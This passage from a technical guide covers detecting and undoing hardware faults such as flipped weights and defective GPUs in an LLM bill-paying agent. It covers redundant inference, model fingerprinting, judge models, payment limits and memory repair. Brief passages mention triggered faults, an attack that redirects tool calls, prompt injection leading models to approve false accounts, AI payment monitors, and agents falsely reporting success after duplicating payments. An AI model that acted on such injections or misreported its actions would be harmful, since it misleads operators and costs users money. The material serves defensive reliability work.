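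An exact match requires both copies to run the same model and software on the same type of GPU, so they share software bugs and design flaws and can produce the same wrong output. An operator who only wants to find defective chips and flipped bits can accept this. Finding software errors as well requires copies that differ, and the program comparing them must then tolerate small differences in their output.

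### Comparing actions instead of text

A program can tolerate such differences more easily if it compares the copies' proposed actions rather than their wording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, using simulated tools and the usual setting for random sampling. Two runs of the same task chose largely the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on the tools' arguments averaged 0.69, and the final texts were identical in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons.

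Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, whereas differences in the choice of tools did, and suggests monitoring the order of tool calls as a low-overhead sign of reliability. With a corrupted model, this monitoring would miss the most dangerous failure, which is a correct sequence of tool calls with a wrong argument, such as a payment of 842 euros instead of 84.20.

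The program around the bill-paying assistant should therefore compare only the arguments that determine how much money is sent and where. It can convert "84.2" and "84.20" to 8,420 cents, remove spaces from the account numbers, and require exact agreement on amount, currency and account. It can ignore the wording of the payment reference unless the supplier needs it to identify the invoice. Clear instructions also help, since agreement on arguments in Yagubyan's tests averaged 0.72 for well-defined tasks and 0.52 for ambiguous ones.

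### When to compare in a long task

Two agents that work through a whole task separately will soon diverge, even if neither is faulty. If they had a 95 percent chance of choosing the same action at each step, they would still be on the same path 77 percent of the time after five steps and 13 percent after 40. Yagubyan found that 60 percent of first differences appeared within the first two steps. By the time both agents are ready to pay, they may have read different documents, so comparing their payments is a poor test for hardware faults.

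It is better to let one copy carry out the task and bring in the other just before an irreversible action. When the first copy proposes a payment, for example, the program holds it. The program then sends the second copy the recorded text that came before the proposal and asks for the next action. The second copy has to process this text itself, because copying the first one's KV cache would copy its errors too. If the two proposals match, the program sends the payment once. If they differ, it asks a person.

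Both copies start from the same text, so their earlier steps can't differ, but that text may already contain an error. If a fault made the first copy misread the invoice and write "amount due: 842 euros" in its notes, the second copy may repeat the figure. To avoid this, the program can give the second copy only the user's request and the original tool results, including the full invoice, so that it has to find the amount itself.

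Leaving out the notes does not help if the first copy looked up the wrong supplier, because the tool result then contains a real account number for the wrong company. The program should also compare the lookup that supplies the account number. It can skip the comparison for other calls that change nothing outside the agent, such as searches.

### Cost and coverage for the bill-paying assistant

No published study appears to have tested redundant inference against weight faults in agents. Rubey and colleagues injected weight faults into agents but tested no defence. Huang and colleagues tested their duplicate first token only on computation faults in single answers. We therefore have to infer from how the faults work what each arrangement would catch.

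| Arrangement | Flipped weight | Defective arithmetic | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums with saved row sums | Detects larger changes | Detects large errors in the checked multiplications | Roughly 6–13% of running time |
| Repeat the payment step on the same GPU | No | Only if the error does not recur | One more call per payment |
| Second copy for the lookup and the payment | Yes, if it changes either call | Yes, if it changes either call | Another 54 GB of weights and two more calls per bill |
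| Two complete runs of every task | Yes, but sound runs also drift apart | Yes, with the same problem | Double the hardware |

Running a second copy of the model for the lookup and the payment gives the best coverage for the time it takes, but the copy's weights occupy 54 GB of memory however little it runs. An operator with two 48 GB cards would have to buy two more. A company that already has two servers avoids this expense, because each server can do its own work and check the other's payments, provided that they don't share a cache.

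False alarms also take up staff time. If two working copies disagreed on one payment in 200 and the assistant made 100 payments a day, somebody would have to investigate a harmless difference about every other day. The program can reduce these false alarms by repeating the disputed step several times on both copies. If a copy's answers vary between runs, chance is the likely cause. If each copy keeps giving the same answer and the two still disagree, the operator should take both out of service and test them.

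An operator with a single GPU can get some of this protection by renting a second GPU once a day and replaying a sample of the previous day's payments on it. If the sample covers 5 percent of payments and a fault corrupts every payment, the operator will find it after about 20 payments on average. If the fault corrupts only one payment in 100, finding it takes about 2,000. This check finds lasting faults cheaply, but only after the wrong payments have gone out.

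## Comparing the agent with a trusted reference model

An operator can look for changes caused by a flipped weight, such as an altered payment order, by comparing the agent's answers with those of the intact model. This requires either a clean copy of the weights, which can process any input the agent has processed, or stored answers from a clean copy, which cover only the recorded prompts. A different model can't show what the original would have answered, but it can judge whether a proposed payment fits the invoice.

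| Reference | What the operator needs | Open to a customer who sees only an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy of the same weights | The weights, and separate hardware to run them | Only if the weights are public |
| Stored answers from a clean copy | A set of prompts, and answers from a time when the model was sound | Yes, but with a secret model the customer has to assume it was sound at the start |
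| Different model as judge | Another model, the proposed action and the documents behind it | Yes |

### Finding the damaged part with BitFlipScope

A clean copy can help to locate the damage. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, narrow the search in three steps. Each of the model's blocks passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, to the next. The program gives the same text to the suspect model and the clean copy, and after each block it calculates

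*d* = 1 − cos(*h*_clean, *h*_suspect),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists are identical. Up to the damaged block, *d* stays near zero, and there it jumps. Rounding also causes small differences, so the researchers first compare clean runs with each other and set the alarm threshold at a value that 99.9 percent of those differences stay below. Further sharp rises in *d* reveal further damaged blocks.

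The second step repeats the comparison inside the suspect block to find out whether the attention layers or the layers after them are damaged. In the third step, the program hashes the weight tables in the damaged layers and compares individual weights only in tables whose hashes differ, which identifies the flipped bit. Copying the damaged table from the clean model fully restored accuracy in every case the researchers tested. For a model with 16 blocks, they calculate that the search compares about 17 million individual weights instead of 1.9 billion.

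This method is less useful than it looks from the numbers if the operator has an undamaged model file nearby. Karamat and colleagues argue that slow storage and networks often make a full comparison impractical, and that the saved file may itself be damaged. But if the operator saved a separate fingerprint for each table at load, checking those fingerprints would find the damaged table without running the model. Reloading all 54 GB of the bill-paying assistant's weights over the 25 GB per second link assumed earlier would take about two seconds. Locating the flip is still useful for investigating the fault, for example to check whether the same part of the memory keeps failing.

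On a small device with a slow connection, repairing a few weights is more attractive than reloading them all. Tahmasivand and colleagues' test-text method, LM-Fix, can recover up to 50 damaged weights per layer by solving a set of linear equations, using stored extra data equal to 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's size. They report that this is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

#### Searching without a clean copy

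BitFlipScope also has a method for operators who have only the damaged model. It relies on the fact that each block adds its own result *F* to the hidden state it receives. The program multiplies that contribution by a factor α, which is normally 1:

*h*_next = *h* + α × *F*(*h*).

It tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measures the loss on a set of test questions. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct answers a lower probability. Changing α in an intact block has little effect. In the tests, amplifying a damaged block raised the loss sharply, and weakening it lowered the loss. The program adds up the absolute changes for each block:

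score = Σ | loss(α) − loss(1) |.

The program flags the block with the highest score if that score is far enough above the median. It then switches off the block's contribution and repeats the search until no block stands out. For a model with 32 blocks, trying eight values of α per block takes 256 runs of the test questions, and trying only two takes 64 runs. As few as 64 questions were enough to rank the damaged block first in all four cases on the smaller model.

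Since the program has no clean weights to copy, it repairs the model by leaving the damaged block switched off. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's score from 3.2 to 51.0 percent, compared with 61.0 before the fault. An 8-billion-weight model went from 3.9 to 56.0 percent, compared with 69.0 before the fault. A model that has lost 10 to 13 points should not keep paying bills, but it might answer questions where a mistake would do no harm until somebody can reload it.

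#### What the tests covered

Karamat and colleagues tested only these two models. They flipped single bits in four blocks of each model, choosing the bits with a method that looks for the most harmful ones. Their program found the damaged block every time. When they corrupted two blocks of the smaller model at once, it found both. They saw no false alarms on an intact model but do not say how many runs they did.

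All the single faults in the repair test ruined the model. Random guessing on the four-choice MMLU questions scores about 25 percent, so a model that scores 3.2 percent rarely produces a usable answer, and such damage is easy to notice without a special method. The study did not test agents or faults that leave the text fluent. If a flip only made the assistant confuse two suppliers, the loss on general knowledge questions would probably stay the same, and the search without a clean copy would miss the flip.

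### Checking that a provider runs the claimed model

Methods for checking a provider's model were designed to detect whether the provider is secretly serving a cheaper or altered one. They may also reveal faults, since a damaged model differs from the one the provider advertises.

#### Fingerprints of the hidden state

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record part of the last hidden state along with the answer. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks the 128 largest values and their positions. It then calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its 128 coefficients at two bytes each, whereas storing each value and its position directly would take six bytes. With two bytes of extra information, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

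To check an answer, a verifier feeds the whole text through a clean copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the exponents and fractions of the recorded values with its own. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the fractions are too far apart. When the same model ran on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers set the limits after analysing the same measurements, so it may do less well on new data.

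Ong and colleagues did not test bit flips. A fault that changes one digit without disturbing the hidden state much could fall within the tolerance of 38 values in 128, and they expect the method to have trouble detecting slight changes from further training. A flipped weight in the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into scores for the possible tokens, would go undetected because it takes effect only after the recorded values are computed.

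The verifier doesn't have to check every answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. The developers used TOPLOC to check the output, and could save time by checking only a random sample because nobody knew in advance which answers they would pick.

#### Checking the tokens themselves

The main method in *DiFR* needs only the tokens that the provider returned. When a model samples a token at temperature *T*, common serving software adds a random number *g* to each candidate's score *s* and picks the candidate with the highest total:

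*z* = *s* + *T* × *g*.

A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce every *g*. The verifier runs the text through a clean copy of the model and calculates, at each position, how far the total for the provider's token is below the highest total. The difference is zero if both chose the same token, as they did for more than 98 percent of tokens.

The size of the shortfall helps tell a fault from rounding. Suppose the assistant has written "84", and the clean copy gives the decimal point a total of 14.0 and the digit 2 a total of 6.0. If the running model writes the 2 next, the shortfall is 14.0 − 6.0 = 8.0. Rounding would typically produce a much smaller shortfall, such as 0.02, because it mostly matters when two candidates are nearly tied.

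The researchers could reliably detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens. Detecting a KV cache compressed to 8 bits usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did not test bit flips, but they simulated a software bug that resembles an intermittent fault. In 1 percent of cases, the bug picked at random from the 2 or the 32 most probable tokens, regardless of their scores. The method detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On a mixture-of-experts model, the average shortfall did not reveal the two-token version, because correct runs on different GPUs also varied. Detection scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations did reveal it.

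For a payment, the operator of the bill-paying assistant should look at the largest shortfall among the tokens of the amount and the account number rather than the average shortfall, because one wrong digit barely changes an average over thousands of tokens.

For an open model, a customer can use this method without the provider's help by requesting answers at temperature zero. This removes the random term, so the clean copy's highest-scoring token should match the provider's. At other temperatures, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. *DiFR* also presents a more sensitive version, which compares compressed internal values. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it requires the provider to record and send those values.

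*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with those of a local clean copy, without needing a shared seed or internal values. The paper evaluates the test on compressed, retrained and substituted models. According to *DiFR*, the test needs about 100 local answers per prompt and does not reliably detect 8-bit compression, so it is unlikely to detect a fault that rarely changes an answer.

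#### Watching an API whose weights are secret

A customer who doesn't have the model's weights can compare an API's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token at intervals and test whether the average log probability has shifted. They detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) analyses the first token of the answer instead, and evaluates this method on changes such as further training and the removal of weights.

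Such a test compares the API only with its state on the first day, so a fault that was already present then goes unnoticed.

The tests are also much better at finding changes that affect all of a provider's servers than at finding one defective GPU. If one GPU in 3,700 is defective, as estimated earlier from training data, and each request runs on a single GPU chosen at random, the chance that at least one of 60 test requests reaches a defective GPU is only 1.6 percent.

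#### Comparing tool calls across providers

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open Kimi K2 models, publishes a test designed for agents. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. One measure is whether the model calls a tool in the same cases:

F1 = 2 × (cases where both call a tool) / (provider's calls + official calls).

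The other measure is the share of the provider's tool calls that satisfy the tool's schema. A provider can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the November 2025 results for the model K2-0905, all of Groq's tool calls satisfied the schema, but its F1 was 69.52 percent, below Moonshot's minimum of 80 percent. Together AI met the F1 minimum, but only 71.96 percent of its calls satisfied the schema.

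Ordinary variation between runs limits which faults the F1 score can detect. Moonshot's own API averaged only about 76 percent in repeated runs of another model, K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts any score above 73. Suppose two fault-free runs each make 1,000 tool calls and 760 of them coincide. If a fault suppressed a random 5 percent of the calls in one run, F1 would be 2 × 722 / (950 + 1,000), or 74 percent, and the provider would still pass.

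Neither measure checks whether the tool call's arguments are right. If the agent pays 842 euros instead of 84.20, it still calls the right tool in a valid format, so both measures count the call as correct.

The test did not involve deliberate bit flips, and the known causes of poor results are in software. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the anomalies users reported to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about poor results with the vLLM serving program, advises using model versions with an updated chat template, the pattern for arranging messages into the text the model reads. A bad score is therefore a reason to check the settings before suspecting the hardware.

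Moonshot has since added more checks, including a coding test for agents and maths problems with long answers, which can expose KV cache bugs. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The testing program EvalScope includes a smaller version, *k2 verifier*, which contains 2,000 of the original requests with the official responses, so a customer can run it against any provider of the model.

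| Method | Reference | What the researchers tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitFlipScope | Clean copy, or none | Very harmful flips in one or two blocks | Yes |
| LM-Fix | Stored internal values | Random flips and two targeted attacks | Yes |
| TOPLOC | Clean copy | Other models, prompts and number formats | No |
| DiFR | Clean copy | Compression, wrong sampling settings, simulated bugs | No |
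| K2 Vendor Verifier | Developer's stored responses | Differences between real providers | No |

### How many test prompts it takes

An operator can build a simpler test from the agent's usual tasks. For the bill-paying assistant, each test prompt could be a sample invoice for which an intact model has already written the correct payment order. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest adding such tasks with known answers to LM-Fix in future, because some faults change the content of an answer without visibly degrading it.

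If a fault changes a share *p* of the answers, the probability that *n* different prompts reveal at least one change is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers changed | 60 prompts | 500 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 39% | 95% |

If a prompt has probability *p* of revealing a fault, it takes about 3/*p* prompts to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The prompts have to resemble the agent's real tasks, or *p* will be different in the test than in real use. They also have to differ from one another, because if a flipped weight leaves one answer unchanged, asking the same question 60 times will usually produce the same correct answer each time. Repeating a prompt helps only with faults that come and go.

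Finding rare errors this way takes many tests. If the assistant makes 100 payments a day, a fault that corrupts 0.1 percent of them causes about one wrong payment every ten days. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the operator needs about 3,000 test payments, as many as the assistant makes in a month.

Comparing internal numbers is far more efficient than comparing answers, because a fault can change the numbers without changing the answer. LM-Fix, for example, found most single bit flips with one test text. An operator who has the weights should rely mainly on such comparisons or on fingerprints, and use test prompts to check that the whole agent still works. An API customer may have only test prompts and, with some providers, log probabilities.

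#### When sound models disagree

The formula assumes that an intact model always gives the same answer. Rounding can change the answer even at temperature zero, and *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

Suppose two sound copies differ on 2 percent of the test prompts. With 60 prompts, at least one difference appears in 70 percent of tests even without a fault. Waiting for four differences before raising an alarm cuts false alarms to about 3 percent, but a fault that changes 5 percent of answers would then trigger the alarm only 60 percent of the time, down from 95. For a fault that changes 0.1 percent, the operator would have to distinguish a rate of about 2.1 percent from one of 2.0 percent, which takes roughly 330,000 prompts in each sample by the usual sample-size formula.

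The operator can avoid much of this variation by comparing only the fields that matter for the payment, as when comparing the agent with a second copy of the model.

#### When the tests never touch the fault

A fault that acts only on a trigger word may change none of the test answers. If the trigger is the name of one of 200 suppliers and the test invoices cover 50 of them, the tests have a three in four chance of missing it. Including every supplier takes little extra work and closes that gap, but an attacker could instead choose a product name or a common word that the operator didn't think to test.

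Side effects on other requests might still reveal a fault that needs a trigger. When Wang and colleagues attacked agents using a trigger in the user's request, the agents gave their original answers to 90 to 100 percent of requests without it. If a fault changes 5 percent of such answers, 60 prompts without the trigger will probably reveal it. But two of the six models showed no changes, and some of the differences in the others may have been ordinary variation. Comparing internal numbers is more promising here too, since the altered weights can shift those numbers even when the answer stays the same. Apparently nobody has published a test of this on an agent with a triggered fault.

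Some faults need no trigger but affect only one kind of situation. The fault that Rubey and colleagues replayed raised the success rate of prompt injections by 12 percentage points, but test invoices without injected text would not have revealed it. The increase implies that at least 12 percent of injection outcomes changed, so about 24 prompts with injected instructions would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault, provided the agent's answers were otherwise repeatable.

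### A different model as judge

A judge model checks whether the user's request, the invoice and the proposed payment are consistent. It needs no access to the agent's weights, so customers of a commercial API can use one. It can also catch ordinary mistakes that a clean copy of the agent's own model would repeat. A judge could detect a wrong amount in a correctly formatted payment by comparing it with the invoice. However, no published study appears to have tested a judge against bit flips in an agent, so how often it would catch such errors is unknown.

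A judge weaker than the agent may misread a complicated invoice and reject a correct payment. Suppose it catches 90 percent of wrong payments and rejects 1 percent of correct ones. With 100 payments a day, it raises about 365 false alarms a year. At ByteDance's rate, the chance that the assistant's GPU becomes defective in that year is about 0.3 percent. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a genuine one too.

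Some disagreements have no single right answer. If a supplier offers a 2 percent discount for early payment, the agent may deduct it while the judge calculates the full amount. The user's instructions should settle such cases, because neither model can infer the user's preference.

The operator can reduce both problems by asking the judge a narrower question. The program can give the judge only the request and the invoice and ask for the amount and account number, rather than ask whether a payment of 842 euros looks right. The judge doesn't see the agent's figure, so that figure can't influence its answer. Ordinary code then compares the judge's answers with the proposed payment, and staff can see at once which field differs.

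A single fault, such as a defective GPU or a bug in the serving software, can also affect both the agent and the judge. Using a judge from another provider avoids most of these shared faults, but the operator then has to send invoices to a second company.

Separate hardware does not protect the judge from prompt injection. Hidden text in an invoice could lead both models to accept a false account number, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A list of approved suppliers is a better reference for the account number than a second model, because the text of an invoice can't change the list.

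## Limiting, stopping and undoing what a corrupted agent does

Integrity checks and repeated inference can miss a fault, or find it only after the agent has acted. The bill-paying assistant therefore also needs limits enforced by ordinary software, which work even when the model's weights are corrupted, and a way to undo its actions.

### Limits outside the model

| Failure | Safeguard | What gets past it |
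|---|---|---|
| Token storm | Output limit, repetition detector | Short or varied nonsense, and the same useless call turn after turn |
| Malformed tool call | Format check with few retries | Any wrong call in valid format |
| Well-formed wrong action | Amount limits, approved recipients, comparison with the invoice, human approval | Errors within the limits, false invoices, bills the agent never pays |
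| Redirected tool call | Short list of tools, log of tool choices | The first redirected calls, whose data has already left |

#### Token storms

vLLM's *sampling_params* page lists settings that limit the cost of a storm. They include a maximum number of output tokens, a separate budget for reasoning, and a detector that ends the output when a pattern of tokens repeats a set number of times. The detector is off by default. Set to stop after 50 repeats of a single token, it would end a storm after 50 tokens instead of letting it run to a limit of, say, 16,000. A threshold of three would be too low, because an account number can contain a row of zeros.

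Such a detector misses some loops because their wording varies. *EMO* (2026) therefore counts the new tokens in an output once it is longer than 4,000 tokens, and stops it when that number stays very low. On a calibration set, it caught 97 percent of the degenerate outputs with no false alarms. Predicting loops is much harder. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a detector that predicted 64 to 76 percent of loops but also flagged 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs. An agent hardly needs such a prediction, since little is lost if a loop is stopped soon after it starts.

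A repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, is a poor substitute. vLLM's version also penalises tokens in the prompt, including those of the account number that the assistant has to copy. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which a strong penalty made 22 of 30 programs run to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax.

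#### Malformed calls

A format check compares each tool call with the tool's schema and returns an error if they don't match. A damaged agent sometimes corrects its call after such an error, so one retry on the same model is reasonable. If the retry also fails, the program should send the step to another GPU with its own copy of the weights. If an undamaged agent gets the format wrong in 2 percent of its calls, and these errors are independent, the chance of three calls in a row failing is about 1 in 125,000. A badly described tool can also cause repeated errors, but an undamaged copy would then make them too.

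Serving software can prevent malformed tool calls by allowing only tokens that fit the schema, but this may do more harm than good when the model is corrupted. A model that would have written nonsense in a payment's amount field now has to write a number there, so a harmless error becomes a correctly formatted payment. The operator also no longer sees the malformed calls that could have warned of the corruption.

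#### Wrong amounts and recipients

The agent might get around a 200-euro cap on single payments by splitting 842 euros into five smaller payments, so the cap should also apply to the total it sends to one supplier in a month. A list of approved account numbers stops payments to strangers but not to the wrong supplier on the list.

A stricter check uses ordinary code to read the amount, account number and invoice number from the invoice and release the payment only if they match the order. This works best with electronic invoices in a fixed format, because software that reads scanned invoices also makes mistakes.

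Research on ordinary agent failures suggests that such comparisons are worthwhile. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on that evidence. Only one of the 95 errors began in the model or its hardware, so we can learn little from the study about how often a corrupted agent would overlook such evidence.

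Adding more approvers helps only if they use different evidence. In a study of AI monitors that approve payments, cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent at the same level of safety. Two models that read the same invoice count as one source, so a second source has to be a separate record, such as the list of approved suppliers.

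Human approvers overlook errors too. In one study, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks. The approval screen should show the amount from the invoice next to the amount in the order, without the agent's summary. None of these measures reveals a bill that the agent never pays, so a separate program has to list unpaid invoices as their due dates approach.

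#### Redirected tool calls

A log of tool choices can reveal redirected calls like those in the Flip-Agent attack by Wang and colleagues if it also records which supplier each call was about. Suppose an agent normally uses an outside directory for 5 percent of its lookups, and a fault sends all lookups for one of 200 equally frequent suppliers to that directory. The directory's share of all lookups rises only to about 5.5 percent, but its share of lookups for that supplier rises from 5 to 100 percent. Removing duplicate tools is better, because an agent with only one directory can't choose another.

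### When retrying makes things worse

Retrying a call will probably work after a brief arithmetic error, but a flipped weight remains during retries. If it made the model generate 16,000 useless tokens the first time, three retries may produce 48,000 more.

Asking the agent to reconsider has the same weakness. In 34 of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the error completely. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, even though the models were presumably uncorrupted.

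Retrying a payment can also do direct harm. If the bank doesn't answer, the order may never have arrived, or the bank may have executed it and only the confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated missing confirmations in 12 workflows. Agents that tried again duplicated an action in 53 percent of trials.

### Making actions reversible

#### Request numbers

Checking the bank account before a retry prevents many double payments, but not all. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services, including one for billing. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes when only the confirmation was missing, but in 56 percent when the first request was still on its way. The agent checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first took effect.

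Li proves that checking alone can't solve this without a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a slow request arrives, it looks exactly like a lost one. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore sometimes resend slow ones.

A unique request number prevents duplicate payments if the bank executes at most one request with each number. When all of Li's services accepted such numbers, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the number out of the first request or changed it for the retry. The surrounding program should therefore assign the number and keep it fixed. It should also keep its own record of payments, because the agents reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

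How the program chooses the number matters when the model is corrupted. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it partly from the content of the call. If the first order is for 84.20 euros and the damaged model writes 842 on the second attempt, the two orders get different numbers and the bank may execute both. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead uses selected fields, which for an invoice could be the supplier and the invoice number. Ordinary code should read both from the invoice, since the model could get them wrong.

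The protection also depends on how the bank handles a repeated number. Li's billing service rejects one if the amount has changed, which alerts the operator. The *Agent-First* design returns the stored result of the first call, so a changed amount could go unnoticed. By default it does this for only 24 hours, after which a retry could pay the bill again. If the first order is already for 842 euros, the wrong payment goes through and the number then blocks a corrected order.

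#### Staged payments

In a staged commit, the agent only queues a payment order, and a separate program sends it later. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The system groups actions that belong together and records a request number for each, along with optional instructions for releasing or offsetting the action.

The queue can also hold each order until the weights pass their next integrity check. If the checks run every ten minutes, a payment is delayed by at most a little over ten minutes, which hardly matters for a bill. Checking the weights doesn't help against defective arithmetic, however.

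#### Undo operations

Once an action has taken effect, the operator needs another action to offset it, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) compares two designs. SagaLLM uses a language model to prepare offsetting actions and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS gives an undo agent a list of everything executed. Reverse order matters because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If the assistant created a supplier's record and then booked a payment under it, the program has to delete the booking before the record.

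A corrupted model should not write its own undo steps. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software for this instead. Before an agent changes a row in a database, the system saves the old values so that it can restore them. It also takes snapshots of local files and running programs. This added 1 to 3 percent to the completion time of administration tasks.

Some effects remain even after a successful undo. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged. If a redirected tool call has sent data to an attacker, no operation can undo that.

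### How well recovery works in tests

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's text and working files at every step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier step, and the system restores the text and files from that point. The agent then continues with a short note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2 percent without the system and 87.8 percent with it. Of 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, the system rescued 30 percent, compared with 8 percent when the agent just carried on.

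These runs contained ordinary agent mistakes, such as a wrong setting that overwrote source files, and no hardware faults. A corrupted agent would choose the restore point and write the note with its damaged weights, so after a hardware fault, a program outside the model should choose the restore point and the operator should discard the note. AgentRewind restores only the working directory, so it can't reverse a payment.

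UndoBench tests recovery from missing confirmations and from actions interrupted halfway. With request numbers on all 12 workflows, two commercial models recovered from a missing confirmation in 97 percent of the trials where they could do the task without a fault. Interrupted actions were much harder to recover from. In four multi-step workflows, agents never recovered with simple retries or request numbers, and checking before retrying raised the recovery rate to only 26 percent.

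Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A flipped weight causes the same problem, because restoring the agent's text and files doesn't repair the model. Restoring an agent can even cause a double payment if it erases the record of the first one, so the list of completed payments must survive the rollback.

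### After an alarm

The operator should first stop all irreversible calls by disabling the payment credentials and freezing the queue. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the damaged model would have to carry out the instruction. Some orders may already be on their way to the bank, so the operator should look them up by request number instead of resending them.

Next, the operator should save the evidence before reloading the model, because reloading overwrites a flipped bit. The evidence includes the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, the sampling settings and random seeds, the queue, the agent's notes, the hardware error logs and the software versions. The operator should also save a copy of the weights, which takes only seconds to make, and the KV cache if possible.

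The agent can then move to separate hardware. The new machine should load the weights from a verified file rather than from the suspect GPU, check their fingerprint again once they are in GPU memory, and start with an empty KV cache.

To find the cause, the operator replays the recorded steps on the uncorrupted copy. The tools stay disconnected, and the program supplies the recorded tool results, because a live replay could send the payments again.

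| Result of the replay and checks | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| The suspect weights don't match their fingerprint, and the sound copy gives the right answer | Flipped bit or tampering |
| The weights match, but the suspect GPU repeats the error after a reload and another GPU doesn't | Defective arithmetic |
| Both machines make the error, but another version of the software doesn't | Software error |
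| Every copy and version makes the error, and the input contains a suspicious instruction | Prompt injection |
| Every copy and version makes the error, and the input looks normal | Ordinary mistake by the model |
| Nobody can reproduce the error | Brief fault, damaged KV cache or random sampling |

More than one of these results can occur at once, so the operator should check the fingerprint even after finding an injected instruction. A defective GPU may also fail so rarely that a single correct replay is weak evidence that the GPU works.

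The program around the model can also produce errors, so it helps to check where an error came from. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a content filter had stopped the model and the program had then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

The operator also has to review everything the agent did since it last passed a check that could have detected the fault, starting with actions that are hard to reverse. For a flipped weight, that is the last successful fingerprint check. For defective arithmetic, it is the last successful comparison with another GPU, perhaps a day earlier. If an intruder may have restored the correct weights before each check, the review has to go back to when the intruder could first have gained access.

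### Errors in the agent's notes

Many agents keep notes between conversations, so a healthy model, once reloaded, will read what the damaged one wrote. If the damaged model noted that City Energy usually charges 842 euros, the reloaded model may accept that amount next month. *MemSecBench* (2026), which studies malicious memories, describes a similar failure in which an agent uses remembered content as a recipient or parameter without validating it enough.

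Few systems can repair such damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

*memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean a memory that contained 30 malicious entries. Deleting entries by their recorded source worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. After a hardware fault, however, the good and bad entries have the same source, the agent itself. Each entry therefore needs a record of when the agent wrote it and on which machine, so that the operator can delete everything the agent wrote on the suspect machine after that machine last passed a check.

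Memory entries that mix correct and corrupted content are harder to repair. In the *memorywire* test, no automatic method short of wiping the memory removed malicious instructions embedded in otherwise correct notes, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review. A damaged agent can create a similar entry by summarising old, correct notes together with a new error. If the summary replaced the originals, the operator can recover them only from an earlier version of the memory.

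The operator also has to find actions that relied on a bad note. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces which later steps used a faulty memory and replays selected ones. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a gate that rejects an action if the information behind it has changed since the agent read it. The gate could stop a queued payment that relied on a note the operator has just corrected.

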